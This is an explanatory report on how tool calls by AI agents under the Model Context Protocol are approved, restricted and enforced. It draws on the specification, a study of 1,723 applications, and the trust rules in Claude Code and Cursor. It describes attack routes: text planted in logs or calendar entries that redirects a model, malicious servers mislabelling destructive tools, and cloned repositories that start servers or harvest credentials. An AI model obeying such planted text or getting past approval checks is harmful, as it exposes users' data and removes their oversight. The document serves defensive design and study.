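# Who controls an AI agent's actions when assistants share tools and reach local and remote resources

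## How an assistant's request becomes an action, and who can stop it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model only reads and writes text. It cannot open a file, and it has no password or network connection of its own. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes working with a model that has no tools. The model suggests a list of steps, and the user carries them out one at a time, opening the document, creating the ticket and sending the email. The model does not receive the result of each step, so it guesses what happened.

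The model's requests are carried out through the assistant application, the program a person opens, such as Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) or Visual Studio Code (Microsoft's code editor). The application sends the model the conversation and a list of available tools. When the model needs a tool, it writes a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that names the tool and gives its inputs. The application recognises the call, has the tool run, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which then answers the user or requests another tool. The application can refuse at every turn of this loop. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security research on agent tools, treats the application as the enforcement point for policy because the model never connects to a data source directly.

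### The protocol and its parts

Some tools come with the application, and others come from outside. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the open standard that applications use to find and call outside tools. MCP's *Architecture overview* names three parts. The host is the assistant application, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is a component inside the host that holds the connection to one server. If Visual Studio Code connects to one server for reading files and another for Sentry, a service that records software errors, it creates two clients. The two servers aren't connected to each other, so anything that passes between them goes through the application.

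The application asks each server for its tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs it accepts. The application merges these lists and gives the model the combined list. The server's author wrote the descriptions, which are most of the information the model has about the tools. To use a tool, the model names it and fills in the inputs. In the documentation's example, the model asks for a tool called "weather_current" with San Francisco as the location, the application forwards the call, and the server returns a line of text with the temperature. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant part of the specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model chooses them based on its interpretation of the request, while the user asks for an outcome and usually does not choose the calls.

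MCP servers can be local or remote, and this difference matters more for control than anything in the message format. A local server is a process that the application starts on its own machine. A remote server runs at a service elsewhere, typically serves many users at once, and usually requires a sign-in. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), an independent reference, a remote server sees what the user sends it, while a local server runs as the user, with access to the user's files. Calling both "servers" invites mistakes about privilege, a complaint that Gaire and colleagues also found in the literature.

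Without a shared standard, connecting ten assistants to fifty services could need 500 separate connectors. With MCP, each assistant and each service implements the protocol once, which makes 60 implementations in all. Anthropic gave essentially this reason when it released MCP in November 2024, saying that every new data source required its own custom implementation. The release added support for local servers to the Claude Desktop app, and Anthropic promised toolkits for remote ones. Two years later, the Model Context Protocol documentation lists Claude, ChatGPT, Visual Studio Code and Cursor among the products that support it. *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's November count of more than 700 million monthly downloads of the code libraries developers use to build on MCP, up from roughly 90 million a year earlier. Downloads are a loose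 measure of use, since automated builds fetch the same library repeatedly. Tool calls are a better measure. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) puts calls from ChatGPT users in August at 98 times their January level, though this multiple doesn't show how many calls they made. The most concrete figure is from a single company, the software monitoring vendor Honeycomb. In the Model Context Protocol project's July release announcement (2026), Honeycomb's Austin Parker said that agents now make nearly 20% of all monthly interactive queries there.

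### One request, seven control points

Suppose a developer asks the assistant on her laptop to summarise last night's log file and post the summary to her team's issue tracker, the web service where the team keeps its bugs and tasks. Her application has two MCP servers: a local one that reads files, and a remote one that the tracker's maker runs, with tools for creating, editing and deleting issues. (Many coding assistants can read files without a server, in which case the application's maker has already settled the first two steps below for the reading half.)

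The request becomes two tool calls. The model requests the log by its path, the local server returns the text, and the application passes that text to the model. Unless the model also runs on the laptop, the log has now left the machine, before anything has been posted to the tracker. The model then writes its summary and calls the tracker's issue-creation tool with a title and a body. The application sends this call over the network with the developer's credential, the tracker creates the issue and returns a link, and the model reports to her that it is done.

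At seven steps, some party could have stopped or changed this before it took effect.

| Control point | Who holds the decision | When |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the server | User, project author or administrator | In advance |
| Letting it load | User or administrator, within defaults the application maker sets | In advance, often once per server |
| Signing in | User, or an administrator for all staff | In advance |
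| Enabling tools | Server operator offers them; user or administrator narrows the choice | In advance |
| Approving the call | User, or a rule or program standing in for the user | At the moment of action, or in advance by rule |
| Limiting the local process | User or administrator, through the operating system | Limits in advance, enforcement at the moment |
| Permitting the action at the tracker | Remote service, under rules its administrators set | Rules in advance, check at the moment |

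**Listing.** Someone has to list each server and how to start or reach it. The developer probably listed the file-reading server herself. The tracker's entry may be in a configuration file that a colleague wrote months ago and that she downloaded with the team's project. If two files define a server under the same name, the application's maker has decided which definition applies. According to Soldani, Claude Code uses the whole entry from the higher-ranking source and ignores the other. The developer may therefore know that the tracker is listed but be mistaken about which entry her application is using.

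A listed server does nothing until the application loads it. In an interactive session, Claude Code asks the user to approve a server listed in a project's file before loading it, so opening a downloaded project does not by itself connect the project's servers. When a script runs Claude Code unattended, the application loads the same server without asking, so whoever wrote the project file in effect makes the decision instead of the user. An administrator, or a user who acts beforehand, can still block the server.

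**Signing in.** The local server needs no sign-in to read the log, because it already runs under the developer's account on the laptop. For the tracker, she signs in once, and the tracker issues an access token, a credential that the application presents with each later call. An administrator may instead have authorised the connection for her. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes an arrangement in which an administrator authorises a connector once and employees find it connected at their first login.

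**Enabling tools.** The tracker's operator decides which tools exist. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server vary the list with the caller's authorisation, so it can withhold the tool for creating issues from a read-only account. The user's side can narrow the list further. This task needs only one of the tracker's tools, so the user's side could remove the one for deleting issues, for example. For connectors tied to a Claude account, an organisation can block an individual tool, which Claude Code then hides from the model, or require a permission prompt on every call to it. Soldani found that the prompt requirement does not reach Claude Code in the desktop app's local sessions, so Claude Code applies the session's ordinary rules instead. A company can also refuse calls on its own network. Since July 2026, each request to a remote server has carried the tool's name in its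 header, so a gateway can read the name without opening the message.

**Approving the call.** Everything so far happened before the developer typed her request, so the approval prompt is the first point at which a person can see the actual file path or the text of the post. The protocol recommends this check but doesn't require it. The two calls deserve different attention because approving the read exposes one file to the model, while approving the post publishes whatever the model wrote. A log can easily contain a password or a customer's address that ends up in the summary. It can also contain text that an outsider planted there to redirect the model. Soldani advises treating every tool result as data and requiring confirmation before any external write.

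A user who tells the application to always allow a tool makes this decision in advance, before she can see the inputs. Unattended work also moves the decision earlier. On 10 November 2026 the Model Context Protocol blog described a draft extension for transferring files under which the host gets the user's approval before it sends a file. If no user is present, a policy determines whether the file is sent. An instruction in the project telling the model never to post without asking makes the model more likely to ask, but it is not a control point because nothing enforces it.

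**Limiting the local process.** The developer's approval to read one log file covers only that call and does not restrict the server's program. The program can still open other files or contact an outside address without a tool call, and so without a prompt. Soldani states explicitly that approving a local server's definition does not constrain what the process does once it has started. Only limits outside the program can constrain it, such as a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts the files and network addresses a process can reach. Someone has to set up those limits before the server starts.

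**Permitting the action at the tracker.** The tracker receives a request with a token and applies its own rules to check whether the token is still valid and whether this account may create issues in this project. The specification requires servers to implement access controls. No setting on the laptop can loosen this check, which makes it the most robust of the seven against a careless user or a compromised application. It also uses the least information, because the tracker receives the inputs to one call but not the conversation, so it cannot determine whether the developer wanted this particular post.

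The July 2026 version of the protocol lets server operators question the user before a call is completed. Instead of a result, the server can return a request for more input. The application then asks the user and repeats the call with the answer included. Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase, a database hosting company, said in the Model Context Protocol release announcement that this lets Supabase's tools ask users to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. Server operators can add such questions even where the application would have allowed the call.

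Once the tracker has created the issue, nobody can stop the action. Soldani warns that cancelling a long-running call in Claude Code only stops the user's side from waiting. The server may already have done part of the job and may carry on with the rest.

### Why one yes does not settle the rest

Asking whether a server is safe to connect runs these steps together. Soldani splits the question into five:

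- configuration: where the application found the server's definition, and which definition won;
- activation: whether that definition may load in this session;
- identity: which account signs in, and what that account may do at the provider;
- tool authority: which of the server's tools the model may call, and with what approval;
- verification: whether the effect at the far end was the intended one.

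Soldani warns that people routinely mistake a yes to one of these for a yes to all. He doesn't count how often this happens, and his handbook relies mainly on Anthropic's documentation rather than on tests of users, so "routinely" is a practitioner's judgement. But the log-file request shows that a yes to one doesn't guarantee a yes to the others. The tracker's entry can be the right one, approved by the right person, while the developer is signed in with an administrator's account that she keeps for other work. She can switch to an ordinary account and still leave the tool for deleting issues enabled. Even if she disables that tool and reads the summary carefully before approving the post, the summary can still go to a project that customers can read, because the model filled in the wrong project name and she checked only the text.

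A successful trial run does not close these gaps. According to Soldani, a connection can take an action only if the token's limits, the account's roles at the provider, the server's implementation, the tools the server exposes and the application's permission rules all allow it. Reading one harmless issue tests none of those limits, so he also recommends attempting something the account should not be able to do and confirming that the provider refuses. Any one of the parties that set these limits can block an action, but none can grant it alone. The local process is the exception. Its reach depends on the laptop's operating system, and none of the five questions covers this directly.

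Verification differs from the other four because it comes after the action. Somebody has to open the tracker and look, because the model's report that it posted the summary is poor evidence that it posted the right thing in the right place. If the issue is wrong, the developer can delete it, but her colleagues or customers may already have read it. Only the seven earlier decisions can prevent that, and products differ a good deal in how they arrange them. Designs can be compared by which of these steps they strengthen, which they move to another party or an earlier time, and which they remove.

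## What the MCP specification asks for and what 1,723 applications do

Products handle tool-call approval differently because the Model Context Protocol (MCP) allows it. The current specification is dated 28 July 2026, and its maintainers plan to publish the next version on 30 March 2027. The current specification describes the messages between applications and servers in detail, including which characters a tool's name should contain. It covers how applications interact with their users in much less detail, and most of that is advice.

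### Requirements and recommendations

The specification uses capitalized keywords to distinguish requirements from recommendations. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines these keywords for internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that there may be valid reasons to ignore an item in particular circumstances, but developers have to understand and weigh the consequences first. An application can therefore skip a SHOULD for a considered reason and still comply with the standard.

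Because tools are "model-controlled", the Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, keeping "a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls. Applications SHOULD also show which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one, and present confirmation prompts. The specification's security advice adds that they SHOULD show users a call's inputs before sending them, so that users can catch accidental or malicious data leaks. But the same page lets developers present tools however they like, and the protocol mandates no particular way of interacting with the user. The previous version, published in November 2025, made the same recommendations and left developers the same freedom (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

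Servers, which carry out the actions, face stricter rules. They MUST validate the inputs to each call, control access, limit how often callers can use a tool, and sanitise what they return. The specification only advises the party that decides whether to request an action on how to handle approval.

The specification's strongest sentence on consent is not formally a requirement. It appears among the principles in the overview, which say that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" and that users must keep control over what data they share and what actions the application takes. These principles are written in lower case, and the overview gives words like "must" formal force only when they appear in capitals. The first version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), already listed user consent and control as a principle.

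According to the specification, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so developers SHOULD build consent into their applications, document the security implications and add their own access controls.

The message format gives a server no way to enforce consent. A tool call contains the tool's name, its inputs, and some facts about the application, such as its protocol version and the optional features it supports. No required field records whether a person approved the call. Adding one would not help much, because the application would fill it in and the server couldn't verify it. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing consent, and the host also keeps the full conversation. This protects the user's privacy, since a weather service doesn't need to read her other messages, but it also leaves the tracker with no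 way to check whether the developer wanted her post.

### Annotations, a server's description of its own tools

An application that wants to ask only about risky calls has to know which calls are risky. The protocol has offered some help with this since March 2025 in the form of tool annotations, short labels that a server attaches to its tools. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog in March 2026 went through the four labels that describe behaviour, all of which are officially hints:

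| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing | How an application might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | It deals with outside parties or content | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

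An application that follows the defaults treats a tool without annotations as one that might delete data and contact the outside world. But annotations are optional, many servers omit them, and applications vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

The bigger problem is that the server's author writes the annotations, so a malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete the user's files. Applications therefore MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The specification uses the stronger word here, but it leaves each application to decide which servers to trust and how much weight to give an annotation.

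The maintainers argued about this from the start. During review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how an application could use a label it knew it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer wanted applications to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including the display title. They compromised on the final wording. It works reasonably well for a company that runs its own internal servers and has good reason to believe their labels, but badly for servers found on the internet. According to the Model Context Protocol post, most applications don't distinguish between the two, because they trust any server the user installs. If such an application also skips confirmation for tools labeled read-only, the server's author decides which calls the user is asked to confirm.

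Accurate labels have limits too, because the risk of a tool, such as one that searches email, depends on what else the model can use in the same session. The post explains this with the software developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", in which an attacker can steal data because an agent has access to private information, reads content from untrusted sources, and can send messages out. Language models can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions hidden in a web page or an email, so text in one place can cause the model to fetch a secret from another and send it to a third. Researchers have demonstrated an attack of this kind with a calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. Accurate labels on both tools would not have removed the danger.

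One remedy would be for the application to track whether a session has taken in untrusted content and, once it has, block any call that might send data out or require a person to approve it. Several of the five proposals for new annotations that were open in March aim to supply the labels this would need. GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote one of them together after running into gaps in their own use of MCP. The MCP group working on annotations still lists how annotations should interact with human approval as an open question.

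When the post appeared, applications made little use of even the existing annotations. They used them most often for confirmation prompts, but none displayed the annotations inside the prompt, where they might help a person decide, and none let users filter tools by annotation. The closest feature in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on. The post advises developers to use annotations for convenience and to rely on sandboxes or network controls for any restriction that must be enforced.

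### How a server can pause a call to ask the user something

An annotation describes a tool in general. When a call arrives, the server often has more specific information, for example that customers can read the project involved. It can then send the user a question through a protocol feature called elicitation.

Until July 2026, the server sent its question during the call, over a connection that both sides had to hold open. This was awkward for services that run on many machines, because the user's answer had to reach the machine that sent the question. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase gave this as the reason Supabase's MCP server could not easily ask questions. The July version replaced the open connection with a repeated call, a pattern named multi round-trip requests.

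Suppose the issue tracker's operator has added a warning for projects that customers can see. Under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* and *Elicitation* (2026), the exchange goes as follows.

1. The application calls the tool for creating an issue. In the same message it declares which kinds of question it supports, and the server MUST NOT ask any other kind.
2. The tracker finds that the project is visible to customers. It creates nothing yet and returns a result of type "input_required", which holds the question and a description of the form to show, here a single yes-or-no field. It can add a string in which it has packed whatever it will need to resume. The first request is now finished, and the tracker doesn't have to remember it.
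3. The application shows the question to the developer. It MUST make clear which server is asking, give her clear ways to decline or cancel, and let her review and change her answers before it sends them.
4. The application repeats the original call under a new identification number, with her response and the unaltered string. The response is "accept", "decline" or "cancel", where cancel means that she closed the question without choosing.
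5. The tracker reads the response and either creates the issue, handles the refusal, or asks again if something is missing.

The string in step 2 needs protection because it passes through the application. If it affects what the caller may do, the server MUST be able to detect and reject an altered string. The server SHOULD also tie the string to the user and the original request and make it expire soon, so that nobody can attach it to a different call later. These measures don't guarantee that a string works only once, so a server that needs this, say for redeeming a voucher, has to keep its own record.

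Servers can use forms to request ordinary information, but for passwords, access tokens and payment credentials they MUST send the user to a web page. The application displays the page's domain, gets her consent and opens the page in her browser. What she types there goes to the page's operator without passing through the application or the model. An "accept" means only that she agreed to open the page, so the server has to check separately whether she finished.

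This gives the server's operator a way to intervene that is independent of the application's own approval rules, but it works only if the application supports elicitation. Developers don't have to provide that support, and without it a server must either act without asking or refuse the call. Even with that support, the Model Context Protocol rules forbid servers from relying on getting an answer. The rules describe the application as gathering the information "from the user or other sources", and again they require no particular interface.

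With the official toolkit for the Ruby programming language, an application can still report a user's approval without asking the user. In Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, the application's developer registers a handler, a piece of code that answers servers' questions, and the toolkit then repeats the call automatically. The handler could open a dialog box and wait, but a developer could also write one that returns "accept" every time. That answer would be false, because "accept" by definition means the user explicitly approved, but the server would receive exactly what it receives when a person clicks a button. Even when the handler does ask the user, a server can supply default answers, which applications that support defaults SHOULD fill in beforehand, and a hurried user may submit them without reading them.

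An operator who needs better evidence can ask for confirmation on the operator's own web page, as with a payment. In the Model Context Protocol's example of connecting an outside account, the server checks that the person signed in on the page is the person the application is acting for. This is harder for an application to fake than a form field.

In June 2025 the Model Context Protocol specification only recommended the duties in step 3, that applications name the server and offer ways to decline. The November version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) required both (MUST), and the July version kept those requirements. User approval of tool calls remained a recommendation (SHOULD) in all three versions. An application that supports questions from servers must therefore give the user a clear way to refuse when a server requests her GitHub username, but it may let the model delete a file without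 asking her.

### What developers built

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) looks at what developers have done with this freedom. The researchers, at New York University Abu Dhabi, collected open-source applications from GitHub and examined how each one lists its servers, how it communicates with them, and what stands between the model's request and the tool.

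To find applications, the researchers ran 46 searches, 17 for phrases such as "MCP Host" in a project's description and 29 for code that an application needs to connect to a server. The searches, the last of them on 11 June 2026, returned 21,355 projects. The researchers removed duplicates, projects smaller than 10 kilobytes, and projects with fewer than ten stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of interest), which left 6,994. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 68 by hand and found that only 21 were applications. The others included servers, toolkits, documentation and a tutorial on computer vision.

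They then had OpenAI's GPT-5 classify every project in the full set using its introductory file and most relevant code. GPT-5 classified 65 of the 68 hand-checked projects correctly. It mislabelled none as applications but missed two of the 21 that were. In the full set, it labelled 1,727 projects as applications, and the researchers found one mistake in a further check of 30. They removed that project and three that were no longer public, which left 1,723.

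The categories came from reading 50 of these applications closely. New patterns stopped turning up after about 30. For human oversight, the researchers ended up with three mechanisms, any of which can occur with the others:

- approval, where the application halts a tool call until the user allows or denies it;
- an allowed list, meaning any setting under the user's control that the application checks and that can switch a server or tool off;
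- logging of connections, tool calls or errors in normal operation.

Two of the researchers separately labelled 29 of the 50 applications to check whether the categories were clear enough. They gave the same label in 75.9% to 93.1% of cases, depending on the category. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.82 across all the labels, which is good. But even though the two had designed the categories, they initially disagreed on nearly a quarter of the applications in the hardest one, and resolved those cases by discussion.

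A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, labelled the full set. For each application it received the introductory file and up to 20 files picked out by a keyword search, and it could answer "Unsure". Its labels matched the researchers' 98.3% of the time on the 50 applications they had read. A later check on 30 randomly chosen applications is probably the better guide, because the categories came from those same 50. In that check, the labels matched 96.5% of the time overall and 93.1% in the weakest category. Both checks exclude "Unsure" answers. The model gave at least one such answer for 529 applications, and the researchers resolved 471 of them by hand.

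Of the applications, 85.2% keep their list of servers in a file, and the others use only a database, which can be the browser's own storage. Developers don't agree on what to name the file. The most common name is mcp.json, used by 30.7% of the applications that keep a file, and another 12.8% use mcp_servers.json. A company that wants to know which servers its staff have connected therefore can't search their machines for one file name, as it could with package.json for JavaScript projects.

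Developers agree much less about oversight:

| Mechanism found in the code | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | 1,557 of 1,714 | 90.8% |
| Enable/disable controls | 1,325 of 1,717 | 77.2% |
| Approval before a call runs | 638 of 1,714 | 37.2% |

The most common combination, in 40.0% of applications, is logging and an allowed list without approval. The user decides beforehand which tools are on, and the model's request is then enough to run any of them. Another 32.3% have all three mechanisms. A further 20.0% have neither an allowed list nor an approval step. Most of these keep a log, which may help someone work out afterwards what happened, but 3.5% of all applications have none of the three.

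The protocol permits chat programs to run tools with or without the user's approval, and the study includes examples of both. NextChat reads its servers from a file, logs the model's request and passes it straight to the tool. ChatMCP opens a dialog that the user can't dismiss without choosing, and runs the tool only if she allows it.

NextChat's approach clearly goes against the specification's advice, but the 40.0% of applications that offer a switch are less clear. A switch gives a person some ability to deny calls, since she can turn the tool off. But it doesn't meet the separate recommendation to present confirmation prompts, and it doesn't show her the inputs to a particular call. If a switch alone isn't enough, 62.8% of the applications depart from a SHOULD. Their developers may have had good reasons, but source code rarely shows whether they did.

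### How far the figures reach

Even allowing for labelling errors, most of the applications probably lack approval gates. The labelling model had to answer "yes" on approval only where the files clearly showed a blocking step, so it could have missed gates in code that the keyword search didn't select. The researchers had noticed this kind of loss when they tried giving the model 10 files instead of 20. If the worst error rate in the later check, about 7%, applied to approval and every error was a missed gate, the share with approval would rise from 37.2% to about 44%. This is a rough bound because the check covered only 30 applications.

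The mix of applications matters more, because a missing prompt means little in a relay that has no user in front of it. Majeed and colleagues classed 68.7% of the applications as assistants for end users, 21.6% as tools that developers use to build or test AI systems, and 9.7% as infrastructure that manages servers or relays their messages. The study gives no separate approval rate for assistants, but even if all 638 approval gates belonged to them, only about 54% of the roughly 1,180 assistants would have one.

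Having an approval gate in the code also doesn't mean that a person reviews each call. 5ire, another of the applications, lets the user allow a tool once, always or never, and the study counts it as having approval whichever option the user picks. If the user picks "always", the gate stops asking about that tool. The share of tool calls that anyone reviews therefore can't be inferred from the 37.2%, and the study has no data on actual use. It also counts all applications equally, whether they have ten stars or tens of thousands.

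The 1,723 applications don't include the largest closed products, because the researchers could read only public code. Tests from the outside are more useful for those products. Majeed and colleagues cite one by Huang and colleagues, who attacked seven well-known applications, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, with malicious servers and looked for warnings, confirmation dialogs and blocked calls.

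The three mechanisms cover only what the application does about its own tool calls, so an application with "no active gate" may still be limited in other ways. Its developer may run the whole agent inside a sandbox or connect it only to a read-only account. The study also doesn't cover the new way of pausing calls, because its searches ended seven weeks before the July version came out. The researchers did not count incidents, so the study can't show whether applications without approval have caused more harm than those with it.

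### Leaving approval to applications, or setting a minimum

One argument for the present arrangement is that these programs vary widely. A chat app on a phone can show a dialog, but an overnight job has nobody to show it to, and a relay has no screen of its own. The Model Context Protocol post says that, among MCP's users, developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while companies ask for more detailed annotations than exist. A single required prompt would suit neither group. The Model Context Protocol specification likewise requires everyone to follow the basic message rules but leaves most other parts to each application's needs. Another argument is that a careless developer could ignore a MUST about as easily as a SHOULD, because a server can't see whether an application asked anyone.

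However, people connect the same services to different applications. Someone who moves from ChatMCP to NextChat with the same server and account loses the approval step, and the server wouldn't warn her. The server's author can't count on an approval prompt either, and has to design each tool as though the model's request will run without approval.

Majeed and colleagues compare MCP with ordinary software libraries. A programmer's code determines when a library runs, so reviewers can inspect every use in advance, and scanners can check the list of libraries against databases of known flaws. With MCP, the model chooses the call while the program is running, so the last chance to intervene is at the call itself, where most of the applications have no approval step. The stakes have also risen, because tools that change something in the outside world went from 27% to 65% of tool usage between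 November 2024 and February 2026, according to Stein's analysis of 177,436 published tools, which the researchers cite.

The variety of applications is a good argument against a standard dialog, but a weaker one against a minimum set of things the user must be able to do, with the design left open. The rules on servers' questions already take this approach. They require a clear way to decline but don't prescribe what it looks like. A Model Context Protocol proposal on installing local servers with one click goes further. Under it, the application MUST display a warning and the exact command, untruncated and with all its arguments, before running any installation command. Visual Studio Code and Cursor already had consent dialogs for such installations, so the proposal turned an existing practice of leading products into a general rule.

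A similar rule for tool calls might say that when a user is present, the application must let them require approval before a tool changes something. Unattended work would need a different rule, probably a policy set beforehand, and the maintainers would have to decide what it must contain. They would also have to decide who determines whether a tool changes something, since the server's own label is not reliable enough. Servers still couldn't check whether applications comply, but outsiders could, by testing them or by reading their code as Majeed and colleagues did.

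The official toolkits may matter more than the specification's wording. In the study, 81.1% of applications use one to communicate with their servers, and the developers of the rest wrote that part themselves. If the toolkits blocked tool calls by default until the developer supplied an approval function, most new applications would start with an approval step. Some developers would no doubt approve every call automatically, but they would have to write a function to do it.

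## Claude Code and Cursor: tool settings that travel with a project

Claude Code and Cursor, an AI code editor, can both read their list of MCP servers from a file inside a project. Software teams usually keep a project in a repository, a folder with a history recorded by the program git. Each member clones the repository, making a full copy, and regularly pulls in the others' changes. A server list in that folder gives the whole team the same tools without each person having to set them up. But the entry for a local server is a command to run, so anyone who can change the repository can choose programs for the assistants to start on other people's machines. Both products therefore need rules about when a list written by someone else takes effect.

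### Three places to define a server

Claude Code users can add an MCP server at one of three scopes. The scope determines where Claude Code stores the server's entry and who else gets it.

| Scope | Where Claude Code keeps the entry | Where the server loads | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local (the default) | .claude.json in the user's home folder, under the project's path | That project | Only the user |
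| Project | .mcp.json at the top of the project folder | That project | Everyone with a copy of the repository |
| User | .claude.json in the user's home folder | All of the user's projects | Only the user |

The word "local" is confusing because it refers to two different places. A local-scope server is configured in the user's home folder, but the personal settings file, .claude/settings.local.json, is inside the project and can hold the user's approvals.

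If the same server name appears in more than one scope, local takes precedence over project, and project over user. Plugin servers come next, followed by connectors from the user's Claude account. Claude Code compares plugins and connectors by address or command instead of by name, so it detects duplicates even when their names differ. Since version 2.1.259, a server that an organisation provides through managed settings takes precedence over all others.

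The order lets a shared file replace a person's own definition. Suppose the developer has defined a server called "tracker" for all her projects, and a colleague's .mcp.json also defines a "tracker" at another address. Once she approves the colleague's entry, Claude Code uses it in that project instead of hers. It shows a warning about the clash in its server list. Claude Code stores sign-ins by address, so her existing sign-in does not carry over to the new one.

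In the format Anthropic describes, a permission rule that lets tools run without a prompt identifies the server by name. If she wrote a rule to allow every tool on her own "tracker", it would also match the tools on her colleague's "tracker". She can avoid this by adding her own definition at local scope, which takes precedence. Cursor's *MCP integrations* describes just two files, one for the project and one for all of a user's projects. Cursor merges them and uses the project's entry when they conflict, so a user can't use either file to give a personal entry priority over the team's.

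### From a cloned file to a running server

Suppose the colleague has committed the .mcp.json file, adding it to the repository's shared history. The file lists two servers, the remote issue tracker and a local server that checks code style. When the developer clones the repository to her laptop, nothing starts, because cloning only copies files. If she then asks Claude Code to list its servers, it marks both as pending approval and doesn't contact either.

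When she first starts an interactive session in the folder, Claude Code asks whether she trusts it, a check known as workspace trust. Her answer covers much more than MCP. If she says yes, Claude Code also applies any rules in the project's settings that let tools run without a prompt, and opens any extra folders those settings list. Anthropic says the dialog shows her these rules and folders before she answers. Claude Code remembers her answer for later sessions and applies it to the whole repository, except any other repositories nested inside it.

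Claude Code then asks whether she approves the servers in .mcp.json. If she does, it starts the style checker as a process under her account and connects to the tracker, where she still has to sign in. Her approvals last until she resets them. Claude Code applies its ordinary permission rules to the model's calls to the servers' tools.

The colleague's file can also affect what the developer's machine sends to a server. A committed file shouldn't contain passwords, so an entry can refer to environment variables, which are named values that programs on the machine can read, and Claude Code fills in each user's own values. But the file's author chooses which variables to include, so a project could use them to collect users' credentials. To protect important credentials, Claude Code leaves certain variables blank for remote servers, including those for its own access keys and those of cloud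 providers. It still fills in others, such as API_KEY.

Even an entry for a remote server can name a local command, which Claude Code runs to get the sign-in details for each connection. Claude Code runs this command only if the user has accepted the trust question for that project folder itself. Before version 2.1.238, it did not check for this acceptance in unattended runs.

### Why a cloned repository can't approve its own servers

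Claude Code reads server approvals from settings files, and a repository can include such files. The colleague could commit one that approves every server in the project. If Claude Code accepted it immediately, the colleague would be both listing the servers and approving them on the user's behalf. In a folder the user hasn't trusted, Claude Code therefore ignores approvals in committed files, and the servers stay pending. It still accepts approvals from the settings in the user's home folder, from managed settings, and from settings she passes when starting the program.

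Refusals work differently, because Claude Code honours them from any settings file, including a committed one. Permission rules similarly let a repository the user hasn't yet trusted add restrictions but not loosen them. Rules that block tools or require a prompt apply before the user trusts the folder, while rules that skip a prompt apply only afterwards. A project can also switch off the connectors that Claude Code fetches from the user's Claude account, but it can't re-enable any that the user has disabled.

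The personal settings file, .claude/settings.local.json, is harder to classify. Users normally keep it out of git, so Claude Code treats its contents as the user's own, but a repository's author can commit a file with that name. Claude Code uses git to check whether the repository tracks the file. Running git in an unfamiliar folder is risky because git can run programs that the folder supplies, so Claude Code makes this check only in a trusted folder.

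Before version 2.1.207, Claude Code applied approvals from an untracked copy of this file even in a folder the user had never trusted. Now it waits until the user trusts the folder, unless the folder is the user's own configuration home, which is usually her home folder. Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026), published on 11 July, notes that the same release also stopped using this file for the settings of auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions. Delaying the approvals protects users who receive a project as an archive or a copied folder, where an untracked file may have been written by someone else. Once the user trusts the folder, Claude Code applies the untracked file's approvals regardless of who wrote them.

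Committed approvals also take effect once the user trusts the folder, so trusting it can also approve the project's servers. The security company Adversa AI tested this in four command-line agents: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. According to Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, all four could start a project's servers as soon as the user trusted the folder, and the default answer to the trust question was "yes" in each. Anthropic told the company that it had designed Claude Code to work this way.

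The wording of the trust question therefore matters. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* quotes Claude Code's version as "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" An earlier version warned that the project could run code through MCP and let the user trust the folder with MCP disabled. Anthropic removed that option. Gemini CLI lists the servers by name, so a careful reader can at least see that there is something to check.

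A fault in Claude Code has also bypassed the tool's own rules, silently enabling all of a project's .mcp.json servers on first run. Claude Code Changelog's *v2.1.69* (2026) lists the fix, released on 5 March.

An interactive session skips the server question, as an unattended run does, if it bypasses permission prompts and the user has turned off the warning about that mode. Among unattended runs, Adversa AI is particularly concerned about those on automated build machines that run Claude Code on proposed changes, where the trust dialog never appears. These changes may come from strangers and can include the server list. The machine's operator can reject a server by name, exclude the project's settings, or have Claude Code use only a list the operator supplies.

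### Moving settings between products

Server settings can also move from one assistant to another. The study of 1,723 applications found that many products keep their list of servers in a file. Several products, including Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Cursor, read the same layout, a block headed "mcpServers" with one entry per server. A server's maker can publish one block for all of them, and a user can copy her block from one product to another. The copy includes any access key she typed directly into an entry.

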